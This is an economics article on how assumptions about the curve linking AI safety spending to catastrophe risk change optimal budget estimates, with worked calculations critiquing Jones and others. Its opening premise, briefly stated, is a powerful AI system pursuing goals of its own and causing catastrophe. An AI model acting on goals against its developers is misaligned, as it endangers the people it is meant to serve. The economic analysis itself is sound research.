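# How the assumed curve linking safety spending to catastrophe risk changes the optimal AI safety budget

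## The budget problem and a common starting point for the curves

The optimal AI safety budget is the share of its income that a society should spend on lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe, given that the same money could buy other things. Economists usually take the catastrophe to be human extinction, or something close to it, caused by a powerful AI system with goals of its own or by people who misuse one. Safety spending pays for research on making such systems do what their developers intend, for testing and monitoring them, and for the rules and institutions around them. Economists estimate the right amount with the tools they already use for road safety and pandemics. They put a value on the lives at stake, assume a probability of disaster, and assume a curve that links that probability to spending.

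Nobody has measured how safety spending affects catastrophe risk, so economists choose a shape for the curve and fit it to guesses about today's risk and how much a little more spending would reduce it. Each additional billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk on an exponential curve, while on a power-law curve each doubling of spending does. On a logistic curve, spending achieves little until it passes a threshold. All three curves can have the same value and slope at today's spending, but they diverge at higher spending, and the best budget is often much higher than today's.

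### Willingness to pay without a curve

Economists don't need a curve to calculate willingness to pay, which here means how much people would give up to eliminate the risk entirely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate it for a world in which AI systems have taken over the main decisions in the economy. They compute total welfare in a safe version of that world and in a version with some chance of extinction, then find how far consumption would have to fall in the safe version to make life there no better than in the risky one.

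To eliminate a 10% chance of extinction at the moment of takeover, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. This figure assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that people discount the future at 3% a year, and that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. The cut would be 71% if growth were only 5% and 91% if it were 40%, because people would pay more to reach a better future. The calculation assumes that the payment brings the risk to zero, and doesn't include a safety programme that would achieve this.

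Willingness to pay is 87.5% of consumption whether or not research can reduce this 10% risk, but the best budget depends on what research can achieve. It is zero if no research can reduce the risk, and a billion dollars if a single laboratory could remove the risk for that amount.

Growiec and Prettner compare their figures with actual safety spending, which they put at close to zero percent of world consumption, and conclude that underinvestment is colossal. They may well be right, but their conclusion also requires that extra money reduce the risk at a tolerable rate. The best defence of their conclusion is that willingness to pay is so high that more spending could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk very inefficiently. That supports spending more but doesn't establish how much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the missing step explicit in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce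 A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), where he scales willingness to pay by how effectively the money lowers the risk.

A cost-benefit test of a particular programme only partly answers the budget question. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion, and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low official value for each life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7% a year), the American lives saved are worth $646 billion, which is more than the package would cost.

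The package's return of about $1.60 per dollar is an average over the whole $400 billion. The package would pass the cost-benefit test even if the first $100 billion achieved nearly all of the risk reduction and the other $300 billion was wasted. It would also pass if every further $400 billion cut risk by another 0.1 percentage points, in which case it would be far too small. This doesn't undermine Shulman and Thornley's recommendation, which is to fund every measure that passes the test. A government that tested each measure separately and funded those that passed would in effect trace out the curve.

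### The hazard curve

A hazard curve, written δ(s), gives the probability of catastrophe at each level of safety spending. The safety budget s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk each year until the catastrophe happens or the danger passes. The reducible risk is the part that unlimited spending could remove. Some risk may remain however much society spends, in which case the curve levels off at a floor above zero.

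The steepness of the curve is easiest to discuss in percentages. The elasticity of risk, η, is the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by one percent:

η = −δ′(s) · s / δ(s)

Here δ′(s) is the slope of the curve, which is negative because spending lowers the risk. With an elasticity of 0.01, one percent more spending lowers a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Elasticity is defined at a point on the curve, and on most curves it changes as spending grows.

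Some models work with a hazard rate, which is a danger per unit of time, where others use a one-time probability. The two need converting before anyone compares them. If the hazard rate adds up to H over some period (the cumulative hazard), the chance of surviving the period is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year for ten years gives H = 0.01 and a probability of 0.995%, so the two are nearly equal when risks are small. Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of conversion to turn a 17% risk over a century into 1.85% over a decade, whereas dividing by ten would give 1.7%.

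The difference between cumulative hazard and probability matters a good deal when risks are large. A cumulative hazard H of 2 means an 86% chance of catastrophe, and halving it to 1 still leaves a 63% chance, a reduction of only about a quarter. Multiplying the elasticity of the hazard by H/(e^H − 1) gives the elasticity of the probability. That factor is 0.995 when H is 0.01 and 0.31 when H is 2, so a model with a large elasticity for its hazard rate may have a modest one for the probability of catastrophe. Below, δ(s) always means the probability of catastrophe over the whole period of spending.

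### The condition for the best budget

Let B, the value of survival, be the worth of removing a certain catastrophe, in the same units as the safety budget. A society that spends s then bears two costs, the spending itself and the expected loss from the risk that remains:

s + B · δ(s)

The first term rises with spending and the second falls. Where the sum is lowest, a small increase in s costs exactly as much as it saves, so the derivative is zero. That gives 1 + B·δ′(s) = 0, or

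−δ′(s) · B = 1

In words, the condition is that the last dollar of the budget buys one dollar's worth of safety. If the curve has diminishing returns throughout, at most one budget meets this condition, and that budget is the best one. With such a curve, the best budget is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. On an S-shaped curve, returns rise before they fall, so the condition can hold at two budgets. The smaller of the two is worse than the budgets just above and below it.

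The derivation treats each dollar as equally painful to give up, however many have gone already. That is harmless for a small budget and wrong for a large one. Jones allows for it with curved utility. A representative person with income y spends x on safety and consumes c = y − x. She chooses x to maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·βV, where V is the value of her later life and β discounts it to the present. At the best choice, the consumption she gives up is worth as much as the safety she gains:

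u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

By the definition of the elasticity, −δ′(x) equals η·δ/x. Substituting this, multiplying by x and dividing by c·u′(c) gives

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · [βV / (u′(c)·c)]

The left side is safety spending relative to consumption. The right side contains the elasticity, the risk, and the value of remaining life relative to consumption. The simpler condition, rearranged the same way, is s = η·δ·B. The two conditions nearly coincide for small budgets but diverge as the budget grows. In Jones's utility function, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c², so a person who has already given up a fifth of her income values the next dollar 1.56 times as highly as the first. Her last dollar of safety spending therefore has to return $1.56, which makes the best budget smaller than the simpler condition implies.

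In both formulas, the elasticity η and the risk δ must be their values at the best budget, which depend on the hazard curve. Using today's values instead assumes that the product η·δ stays the same however much society spends. This is equivalent to assuming a hazard curve on which every doubling of spending reduces risk by the same number of percentage points. Jones offers a calculation of this kind as a first pass and notes that it ignores how the terms change with spending.

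### The worked example

A fair comparison requires every curve to start from the same facts. The calibration point is the spending level at which an economist fits a curve to an assumed or observed risk and elasticity. Matched curves have different shapes but the same risk and elasticity at that point. Every curve from here on uses the inputs below.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budget at the calibration point | s | 0.01% of annual income |
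| Risk of catastrophe there | δ | 1% |
| Elasticity of risk there | η | 0.01 |
| Value of survival | B | 12.2 |

The value of life in Jones's model implies that a person's remaining life is worth about 122 years of income. Society pays the safety budget for ten years before the risk either strikes or passes. Spread over those ten years, the loss from a catastrophe that is certain to happen equals 12.2 times annual income each year. No one could pay that much, but the figure can be used to value small risks. Removing a 1% risk is worth 12.2% of income a year for ten years.

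The budget of 0.01% is an assumed round number, chosen for easy arithmetic. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so 0.01% is about $3.1 billion a year. For comparison, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers in the field, lists donations that add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These totals are roughly 0.002% and 0.006% of US GDP, and a smaller share of the world's. They include some double counting because a few funders give through others, and more than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving.

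Those totals leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. If it only equalled the funders' total in 2026, the two together would come to about $3.6 billion, a little above 0.01% of US GDP. The companies' share is harder to estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, judges from rough staffing estimates that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside spending on making the systems more powerful. Even a small share of that spending could be a large sum, however. Goldman Sachs puts global AI investment at 0.9% of world GDP in 2026, and just over one percent of that would be another 0.01% of world GDP. The stipulated figure is therefore a believable order of magnitude for the US economy, but probably on the high side for the world as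 a whole.

The other inputs are less reliable. Growiec and Prettner collect risk estimates that range from below 0.01% to above 95%. The only basis for the elasticity is Jones's judgement that a value of at least 0.01 seems plausible.

With the inputs in place, one can ask what the next dollar would achieve. The marginal benefit-cost ratio R is the value of the risk removed by the next dollar at the calibration point, divided by that dollar:

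R = η · δ · B / s = 0.01 × 0.01 × 12.2 / 0.0001 = 12.2

In an economy of $31 trillion, raising safety spending by one percent costs $31 million a year, or $310 million over the ten years, and lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. In the example, a catastrophe costs 122 years of income, so this reduction is worth about $3.8 billion, or 12.2 times the outlay. R and B are equal here only because η·δ happens to equal s. If society were already spending 0.02% of income on safety, with the same risk and elasticity, R would be 6.1 and B would still be 12.2.

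R is proportional to the elasticity, its least certain input, and would fall to 1 if the elasticity were about 0.0008. At any higher elasticity, the next dollar is worth spending.

Every matched curve gives the same R, because the formula contains only the spending level, the risk and the elasticity at the calibration point, which matched curves share by definition, and B, which has nothing to do with the curve. If returns diminish steadily, R also fixes the direction of the best budget. An R above 1 means that the return on the marginal dollar has yet to fall to one dollar, so the best budget is larger than the present one. An R below 1 means that society has gone past it. (On an S-shaped curve a low R proves much less, since the good returns may lie ahead.)

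More spending can remove at most the whole 1% risk, and removing it is worth 12.2% of income. The best budget therefore cannot exceed the present 0.01% by more than 12.2% of income. Willingness to pay should be used to set this upper limit.

The ceiling on the best budget is high, and a matched curve can come arbitrarily close to it. If the return on the marginal dollar drops from 12.2 to just above 1 immediately after the calibration point and stays there until the risk is gone, the best budget is about 12.2% of income. If the return instead drops to almost nothing at that point, as it might if the field had run out of useful projects, the best budget is barely more than 0.01%. Returns never rise on either curve, and both curves have the same risk, elasticity and R at the calibration point, but their best budgets differ by a factor of about 1,200.

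Neither curve is likely to describe safety research. Realistic curves lie between them, and their position depends on their curvature, which is how quickly the marginal return falls as spending rises. The two extremes still show how much a wrong assumption could matter. A society that planned on the first curve when the second was true would give up 12.2% of its income every year for a decade and get almost no safety in return. Its regret is the welfare it would lose compared with the best budget under the true curve.

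## The exponential curve in Jones's estimate of optimal spending

Jones goes beyond willingness to pay by specifying a curve that links safety spending to risk and solving for the best budget. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and the comparison doesn't show what the spending would achieve. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked what Jones had assumed about the risk removed per dollar, and the answer is that he had assumed an exponential curve.

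### The curve and its inputs

Jones writes the probability of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

Here x is spending per person, N is the number of people, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, so the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀. The parameter α sets how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets population and income to 1, so x equals the safety budget s.

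Few people have any feel for α, so Jones derives it from a question they can at least argue about. If society spent a whole year's GDP on safety, what fraction of the reducible risk would disappear? He calls this fraction ξ and sets it at one half. It is a judgement about an enormous change in spending, whereas the elasticity in the worked example describes a very small one. A year's GDP spread over T years is a budget of 1/T a year, so e^(−αN/T) must equal 1 − ξ, which gives

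αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

With ten years and ξ = 0.5, αN is 6.93.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Reducible share of the risk, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of the reducible risk that a year's GDP removes, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk strikes or passes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

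Jones divides the $10 million value of life that US agencies use by annual consumption of about $56,000 per person. He then scales the result down because the catastrophe comes at the end of the decade, when a typical person, now 40, would have 30 years left instead of 40. Discounting at 1% a year reduces it further, to the 122 years of consumption used in the worked example.

In the baseline, spending one year's worth of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's worth lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

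### Jones's results

With these inputs, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. It removes two thirds of the reducible risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. The elasticity of risk at that budget is 0.275.

Jones then changes the inputs one at a time. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. It drops to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is reducible. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raises the best budget to 29.5%.

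The optimal budget rises and then falls as ξ, the effectiveness of spending, increases. It is 7.2% of GDP when spending a year's GDP removes a fifth of the reducible risk, 15.8% when it removes half, and 12.5% when it removes four fifths. When spending is more effective, the first dollars remove more risk, but they also leave less for further spending to remove. A low optimal budget on an exponential curve can therefore mean that safety research works either badly or very well.

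To allow for uncertainty, Jones draws the inputs at random from the ranges in the table and solves the model ten million times. The optimal budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The budget can be zero because, with an exponential curve, even the first dollar spent has only a limited return. When Jones allows initial risks of up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with a zero budget falls to 12.8%.

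All ten million runs assume an exponential curve. A run can draw a weak effect or a high floor, but not a curve on which the best projects run out early or one on which spending achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold. The range of results therefore reflects uncertainty about the inputs to the exponential but not about the shape of the curve.

### The case for an exponential

Jones assumes the exponential shape without arguing for it. Like his utility function, it lets him solve the model. Such assumptions are normal in economics, and the exponential is a sensible first choice because it has diminishing returns, allows a floor on risk, and needs only one parameter for effectiveness.

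There is also a decent argument for the exponential curve. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous flaw, and each billion dollars pays for a test with a 10% chance of catching it. If the tests are independent, the flaw goes undetected after one test with probability 0.9, after two with 0.81, and after n with 0.9ⁿ. The risk therefore falls exponentially, and each further billion removes less of it only because there is less left to remove. The floor is the risk from flaws that no test could catch.

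The argument holds only if later tests are as good, cheap and independent as the first. If funders pay for the best tests first, or if later tests mostly catch what earlier ones would have caught, each new billion removes a smaller fraction of the remaining risk, and the risk falls more slowly than on an exponential curve. If research builds on earlier results, that fraction may grow for a while.

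Safety spending might even raise the risk, a possibility Jones's curve excludes. The forum commenter who asked about risk per dollar also raised this concern, noting that people in the field often accuse one another of making things worse and worrying about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. This danger is hard to put into a formula, but it is more serious for a budget of 15.8% of GDP than for one of 0.02%. Jones's baseline safety budget is about sixteen times all US investment in AI, which Lashkari (2025), in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put at about 1% of GDP.

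Even where a programme has a track record, economists usually have to assume the shape of the curve linking spending to risk. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's model values a life at $7.5 million before discounting, so Chevalier concludes that the country spends far less on this risk than its usual value of life would justify.

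Chevalier derives a value of life from a total cost by assuming constant returns, which makes the hazard curve a straight line. As she notes, if returns were diminishing, the last dollar bought less safety than the average one, so a government willing to spend it must have valued lives at more than $0.75 million. Jones calculates a budget from a value of life, while Chevalier does the reverse, but both calculations depend on an assumed curve.

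### Elasticity along the curve

On Jones's curve, the elasticity is

η = αNx · (reducible risk remaining / total risk remaining)

Under the exponential curve, the elasticity of risk with respect to spending is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. This elasticity starts at zero and rises with spending. It is about 0.00035 when spending is 0.01% of GDP, 0.03 at 1% of GDP and 0.275 at the optimal budget. It peaks at about 0.28, when spending is around 18% of GDP, and then falls as the reducible risk runs out.

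Before introducing the curve, Jones makes a rough estimate of the optimal budget by multiplying an elasticity of 0.01 by a 1% risk and 180 years of consumption, which gives 1.8% of GDP. On his curve, the elasticity reaches 0.01 only when spending is about 0.29% of GDP. At the worked example's spending of 0.01% of GDP, the elasticity is 29 times lower than in the rough estimate.

An elasticity of 0.01 at today's spending therefore implies that safety spending is far more effective than a ξ of one half does. If half the risk is reducible and the elasticity is 0.01 at 0.01% of GDP, then on an exponential curve a budget of 1% a year for ten years would remove about 86% of the reducible risk. With ξ at one half, the same budget would remove less than 7% of it. Jones doesn't say what level of spending his 0.01 applies to, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself, but a reader who applied it to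 today's spending would overestimate how effective his baseline assumes safety spending to be.

The rough figure of 1.8% is uncertain. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached it with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. By August Jones had gone back to 0.01 and 1%, which give the same result because only the product matters. Lashkari, who discussed the paper at the July meeting, put two question marks over the step that sets the elasticity at 0.01. His slide shows how much the result depends on that step. The rough approach gives about $1,000 per person, while the full calibration gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

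### Counting ten years of costs

Jones's baseline optimal budget, 15.8% of income a year, exceeds the upper limit set by willingness to pay. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth 12.2% of income a year, but only half the risk is reducible in the baseline, so even a programme that removed all of that half at once would be worth no more than 6.1% a year.

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Valuing a life at 122 years of income makes that reduction worth about 0.41 years of GDP, roughly a quarter of the cost.

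The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to 1, so a budget of x means a fraction x of ten years' income, and one year's GDP counts as one tenth in his formula for α. But he measures the value of life in years of consumption, so he uses 122 where the value in units of ten years' income would be 12.2. As a result, the model includes the safety benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

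His August slides call x a one-time investment, which suggests another reading. If x is a share of one year's GDP, paid once, then the cost is right but the effectiveness is ten times too high, because αN should be 0.69 and not 6.93. Either way, the return on the first dollar is

−ln(1 − ξ) · φ · δ₀ · 122 = 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 ≈ 0.42

The first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and every later dollar buys less, so the best budget in the baseline is zero. Figures in the same slides allow a quicker check. Spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If each life is valued at 122 years of income, that reduction is worth about 0.31 years of GDP, less than the amount spent.

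The problem appears only in Jones's formal model. He avoids it in his introduction by dividing the willingness to pay by the number of years, and suggests that 5 to 10% of income a year could be appropriate. The table compares his reported budgets with a recalculation that counts all ten years of costs (or five or twenty, where he changes the period).

| Change from the baseline | Best budget reported by Jones | Return on the first dollar, all years counted | Best budget, all years counted |
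|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| 20% of the risk reducible | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| 80% of the risk reducible | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the reducible risk | 7.2% | $0.14 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the reducible risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
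| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| Five years until the risk strikes or passes | 16.9% | $0.52 | 0 |
| Twenty years | 10.2% | $0.26 | 0 |
| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |

Eleven of the twelve budgets fall to zero, one of them by a narrow margin. Recalculating the simulations in a similar way gives a budget of zero in about 85% of runs instead of 33%. When the initial risk can be as high as 10%, it gives zero in about half of the runs.

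Jones's budgets can still be right if the initial risk is higher, because counting ten years of costs has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. On his curve, his 15.8% is right for an initial risk of 10%, and his 8.3% is right for a risk of 5%. A survey he cites, of more than 2,500 AI researchers, found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Somebody who accepts those estimates can keep budgets of the size he reports. But his claim that such budgets are justified even at a risk of 1% no longer holds, at least if spending a year's GDP would remove only half of the reducible risk.

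The mismatch goes back to the first drafts, and Jones has not withdrawn the results. The January 2025 version has the same curve, inputs and 15.8% figure. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is a chapter in a University of Chicago Press volume, and its abstract repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones still gives an average of slightly more than 8% of GDP, with zero in about a third of the simulations. This suggests that the model hasn't changed. Neither Lashkari nor Chevalier raised the question of units.

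### The matched exponential

The worked example starts from the risk and the elasticity at today's budget instead of from ξ, and its value of survival already allows for ten years of costs. An exponential with no floor that matches them is

δ(s) = δ_c · e^(−k(s − s_c))

where s_c and δ_c are the spending and the risk at the calibration point, and k is the rate at which spending removes risk. The elasticity of this curve is k·s. Setting it to 0.01 at the calibration point gives k = 0.01/0.0001 = 100, so each extra 0.01% of income removes about 1% of the remaining risk.

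The marginal return at the calibration point is R = 12.2, and it falls in proportion to the risk. The best budget, s*, is where it has fallen to 1:

R · e^(−k(s* − s_c)) = 1

Taking logarithms and replacing k with η/s_c gives

s*/s_c = 1 + ln(R)/η

With R = 12.2 and η = 0.01, the right side is about 251. The optimal budget is therefore about 251 times the present one, or 2.51% of income, close to $780 billion a year for the United States. The remaining risk is 1% divided by 12.2, or 0.08%. If we account, as Jones does, for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last, the optimal budget falls slightly, to about 2.46% of income.

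A floor changes the answer a good deal. Suppose that only half of the risk at the calibration point is reducible. The slope there has to stay the same, but now it comes from a reducible risk half as large. Spending must remove that half twice as fast, so k is 200. The marginal return also falls twice as fast as the budget grows, and the formula becomes

s*/s_c = 1 + φ · ln(R)/η

Here φ is the reducible share at the calibration point. The best budget is 1.26% of income, and the remaining risk is 0.54%, nearly all of which spending cannot reduce. Two economists who agree about everything at today's budget and assume exponential returns could still differ by a factor of two over the best budget if one thinks half the risk is unavoidable.

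Either budget is far larger than today's spending because marginal returns on a matched exponential fall slowly at first. The curvature, κ, is the percentage fall in the marginal return when spending rises by one percent. On an exponential curve, κ equals k·s, which at the calibration point is 0.01 without a floor and 0.02 with one. Without a floor, doubling today's budget lowers the return on the next dollar only from $12.20 to $12.08. The next dollar returns about $11 at ten times today's budget and $4.50 at a hundred times.

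Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that spending a third of one percent of US GDP on safety, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. The matched exponential supports this, since the next dollar at that budget returns almost $9 without a floor and more than $6 with one. But on the curve in his own paper, with its baseline inputs and ten years of costs, even the first dollar returns less than $1.

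As with ξ, a higher elasticity doesn't always mean a larger budget. Doubling it to 0.02 raises the return on the next dollar to $24.40 but lowers the best budget without a floor from 2.51% to 1.61% of income, because less money is needed to achieve the same reduction in risk. Halving it to 0.005 raises the best budget to 3.63%. The budget peaks at about 4.5% when the elasticity is near 0.002. At that point, the added spending is 37% of the value of removing the whole risk, a ratio also known from the economics of cybersecurity. At lower elasticities the budget falls quickly, returning to today's level at about 0.0008 when R is 1.

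The elasticity at the best budget is harder to believe. Without a floor it is 2.51, up from 0.01 at the calibration point. The first doubling of today's spending removes 1% of the risk, while the eighth, from 1.28% of income to 2.56%, removes 72% of the remaining risk. The effect grows this much because the curve assumes every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and each doubling adds twice as many dollars as the one before.

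## The power-law curve in models of growth and existential risk

On a power-law curve, the elasticity of risk doesn't rise with spending as it does on an exponential. If the curve is fitted to the worked example, the elasticity stays at 0.01 however much society spends:

δ(s) = δ_c · (s/s_c)^(−η)

Several well-known models of economic growth and existential risk use power-law curves, but they raise different quantities to a power. One of the curves behaves almost exactly like an exponential.

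### What the growth models raise to a power

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, asks how a society that keeps getting richer should trade consumption against safety. His economy produces consumption goods and life-saving goods, such as airbags, new drugs and pollution scrubbers. A person who buys h life-saving goods faces a mortality rate of

δ = h^(−β)

The exponent β (unrelated to the discount factor in Jones's budget condition) is the elasticity of mortality, and it is the same at every h. The mortality rate is one person's chance of dying, not the chance of extinction. Jones (2010), an earlier draft of *Life and Growth* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2016), included a second component of mortality that no technology can reduce, so the curve has a floor.

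Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted the model to catastrophes that threaten everyone at once. His hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where C is the economy's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods and δ̄ is a constant. Consumption now creates danger, because the technologies behind it do. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology exists, whatever the size of the population. If consumption and safety grow in step, the hazard rises when ε is larger than β and falls when it is smaller.

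Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, later joined Aschenbrenner in simplifying the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard rate as

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it consumes. Society spends the remaining share, s, on safety, so x = 1 − s. The hazard rises as technology improves and falls as society gives up consumption.

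Constant elasticity suits these models because growth economists look for paths on which everything changes at a steady rate. Suppose society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into safety. As technology improves, the output of safety goods per person, h, grows at a steady rate g, and on Jones's curve mortality falls at the rate βg. In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard changes at the rate (ε − β)(g + n), where n is population growth. On an exponential curve, the yearly percentage fall in risk would instead grow in proportion to h, doubling each time h doubled.

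Combining power functions also gives another power function. In Jones's model, more scientists produce more ideas, more ideas produce more goods, and more goods lower mortality. Each step is a power function in the long run, so the overall relationship between scientists and mortality is too.

The budget condition becomes simpler too. In Aschenbrenner's model, the best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is

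β · δ · ṽ / (1 − ε · δ · ṽ)

where ṽ is the value of the future relative to current consumption. If consumption carried no danger, ε would be zero and the ratio would be β·δ·ṽ. This has the same form as the condition for s/(1 − s) that Jones's later paper on AI implies, except that the elasticity is now a fixed number.

All of this is mathematical convenience, not evidence about AI safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they chose their formula for clarity, and that their attempt to calibrate it provides no evidence on whether constant elasticity is a reasonable assumption in general.

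### The matched power law

With safety spending as the variable raised to a power, the return on the next dollar falls in proportion to (s/s_c)^(−(1+η)). It starts at R, and the best budget is where it reaches 1:

s*/s_c = R^(1/(1+η))

For the worked example, this is 12.2^(1/1.01), or about 11.9. The best budget is 0.119% of income, close to $37 billion a year for the United States, and the remaining risk is 0.976%. The exponential curve fitted to the same facts gave a budget 21 times as large and a remaining risk of 0.08%.

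The curvature of the power law is 1 + η, or 1.01, at every level of spending. Doubling today's budget therefore lowers the return on the next dollar from $12.20 to $6.06. Under the exponential, the same doubling lowers it only to $12.08.

Under a power law, each equal percentage cut in risk requires society to multiply its spending by the same factor. To remove 1% of the remaining risk, the budget must be multiplied by 0.99^(−100), or 2.73. The first such cut raises it from 0.01% of income to 0.027%, the second to 0.075% and the third to 0.204%. Each step adds 1.73 times the previous budget but removes almost the same amount of risk. The second step costs 0.047% of income and provides safety worth 0.121%. The third costs 0.129% and provides safety worth 0.120%, so it isn't worth taking in full.

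Under the power law, halving the risk would require a budget about 10^30 times today's. Spending all of national income, which is 10,000 times today's budget, would leave a risk of 0.91%. This result is at least as hard to believe as the exponential's prediction that doubling a large budget removes 72% of the risk. Both predictions extrapolate very far from one small fact about today's spending.

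The two curves also respond differently to better research. Doubling the elasticity to 0.02 lowered the best budget on the exponential, but on the power law it raises the best budget from 0.119% to 0.229% of income. Spending on the power law never comes close to removing the risk, so more productive research justifies a larger budget. With the example's risk and value of survival, the best budget on a pure power law rises until the elasticity reaches about 0.22, where it peaks at 0.98% of income.

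### A power of the share still consumed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard also has a constant elasticity, but with respect to the share of potential consumption that society keeps. Its elasticity with respect to safety spending is

η = β · s/(1 − s)

which is tiny at today's budget and grows almost in proportion to spending, much as it does on an exponential. To give an elasticity of 0.01 when spending is 0.01% of income, β has to be about 100. The best budget then satisfies

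(1 − s*)/(1 − s_c) = R^(−1/(β−1))

and comes to 2.505% of income, with a remaining risk of 0.080%. The matched exponential gives 2.511% and 0.082%.

The reason is that (1 − s)^β is very close to e^(−βs) when s is small. Raising the safety budget from 0.01% to 0.02% of income doubles safety spending but lowers the share consumed only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Raising it from 1% to 1.01% lowers the share consumed by almost the same percentage. Equal additions to the budget therefore remove nearly equal fractions of the risk, which is the defining property of an exponential. Two economists could both describe their hazard as constant-elasticity, agree on every fact about today's spending, and still recommend budgets that differ by a factor of 21.

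Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β to 2 in their main simulation, but in an appendix they estimate that it is above 86.7. They base the estimate on a package of measures that Shulman and Thornley costed at $400 billion, about 0.064% of the present value of world consumption over ten years. Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cut existential risk by at least 5.4% of its starting level.

The choice of β determines whether society should spend anything. If the risk is 1% with no spending and survival has the value used in the worked example, the best budget is about 2.7% of income when β is 86.7, but zero when β is 2, because the first dollar returns only 24 cents. In the simulation, year 75 stands for the present, and the optimal path also includes no safety spending until about year 100. This result doesn't justify spending nothing today, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the simulation's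 β and two other parameters partly to make the rise and fall of risk clear on a graph.

The exponent β also matters for their main question, whether faster technological growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. The 2024 text includes a variant in which developing new technology creates the danger, and the hazard rises with the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If society spends nothing on safety, faster development adds to total risk whenever ζ is above 1. If society spends the optimal amount, faster development adds to total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With their γ of 1.5, this threshold is 5 if β is 2 and about 174 if β is 86.7.

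### What happens near zero spending

A pure power law in safety spending sends the risk to infinity as spending approaches zero, but a probability cannot exceed one. Jones's growth model avoids this contradiction because his δ is a rate, and an infinite death rate only means that people die at once. In the worked example, the elasticity is so low that the formula would give a risk of only 1.24% even if the United States cut its safety spending from $3.1 billion a year to one dollar.

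The curve's slope at zero spending, which is also infinite, matters more. It gives the first dollar an enormous return, so the best budget is never zero, however small the risk or ineffective the research. With a pure power law, none of Jones's simulations would have given a budget of zero.

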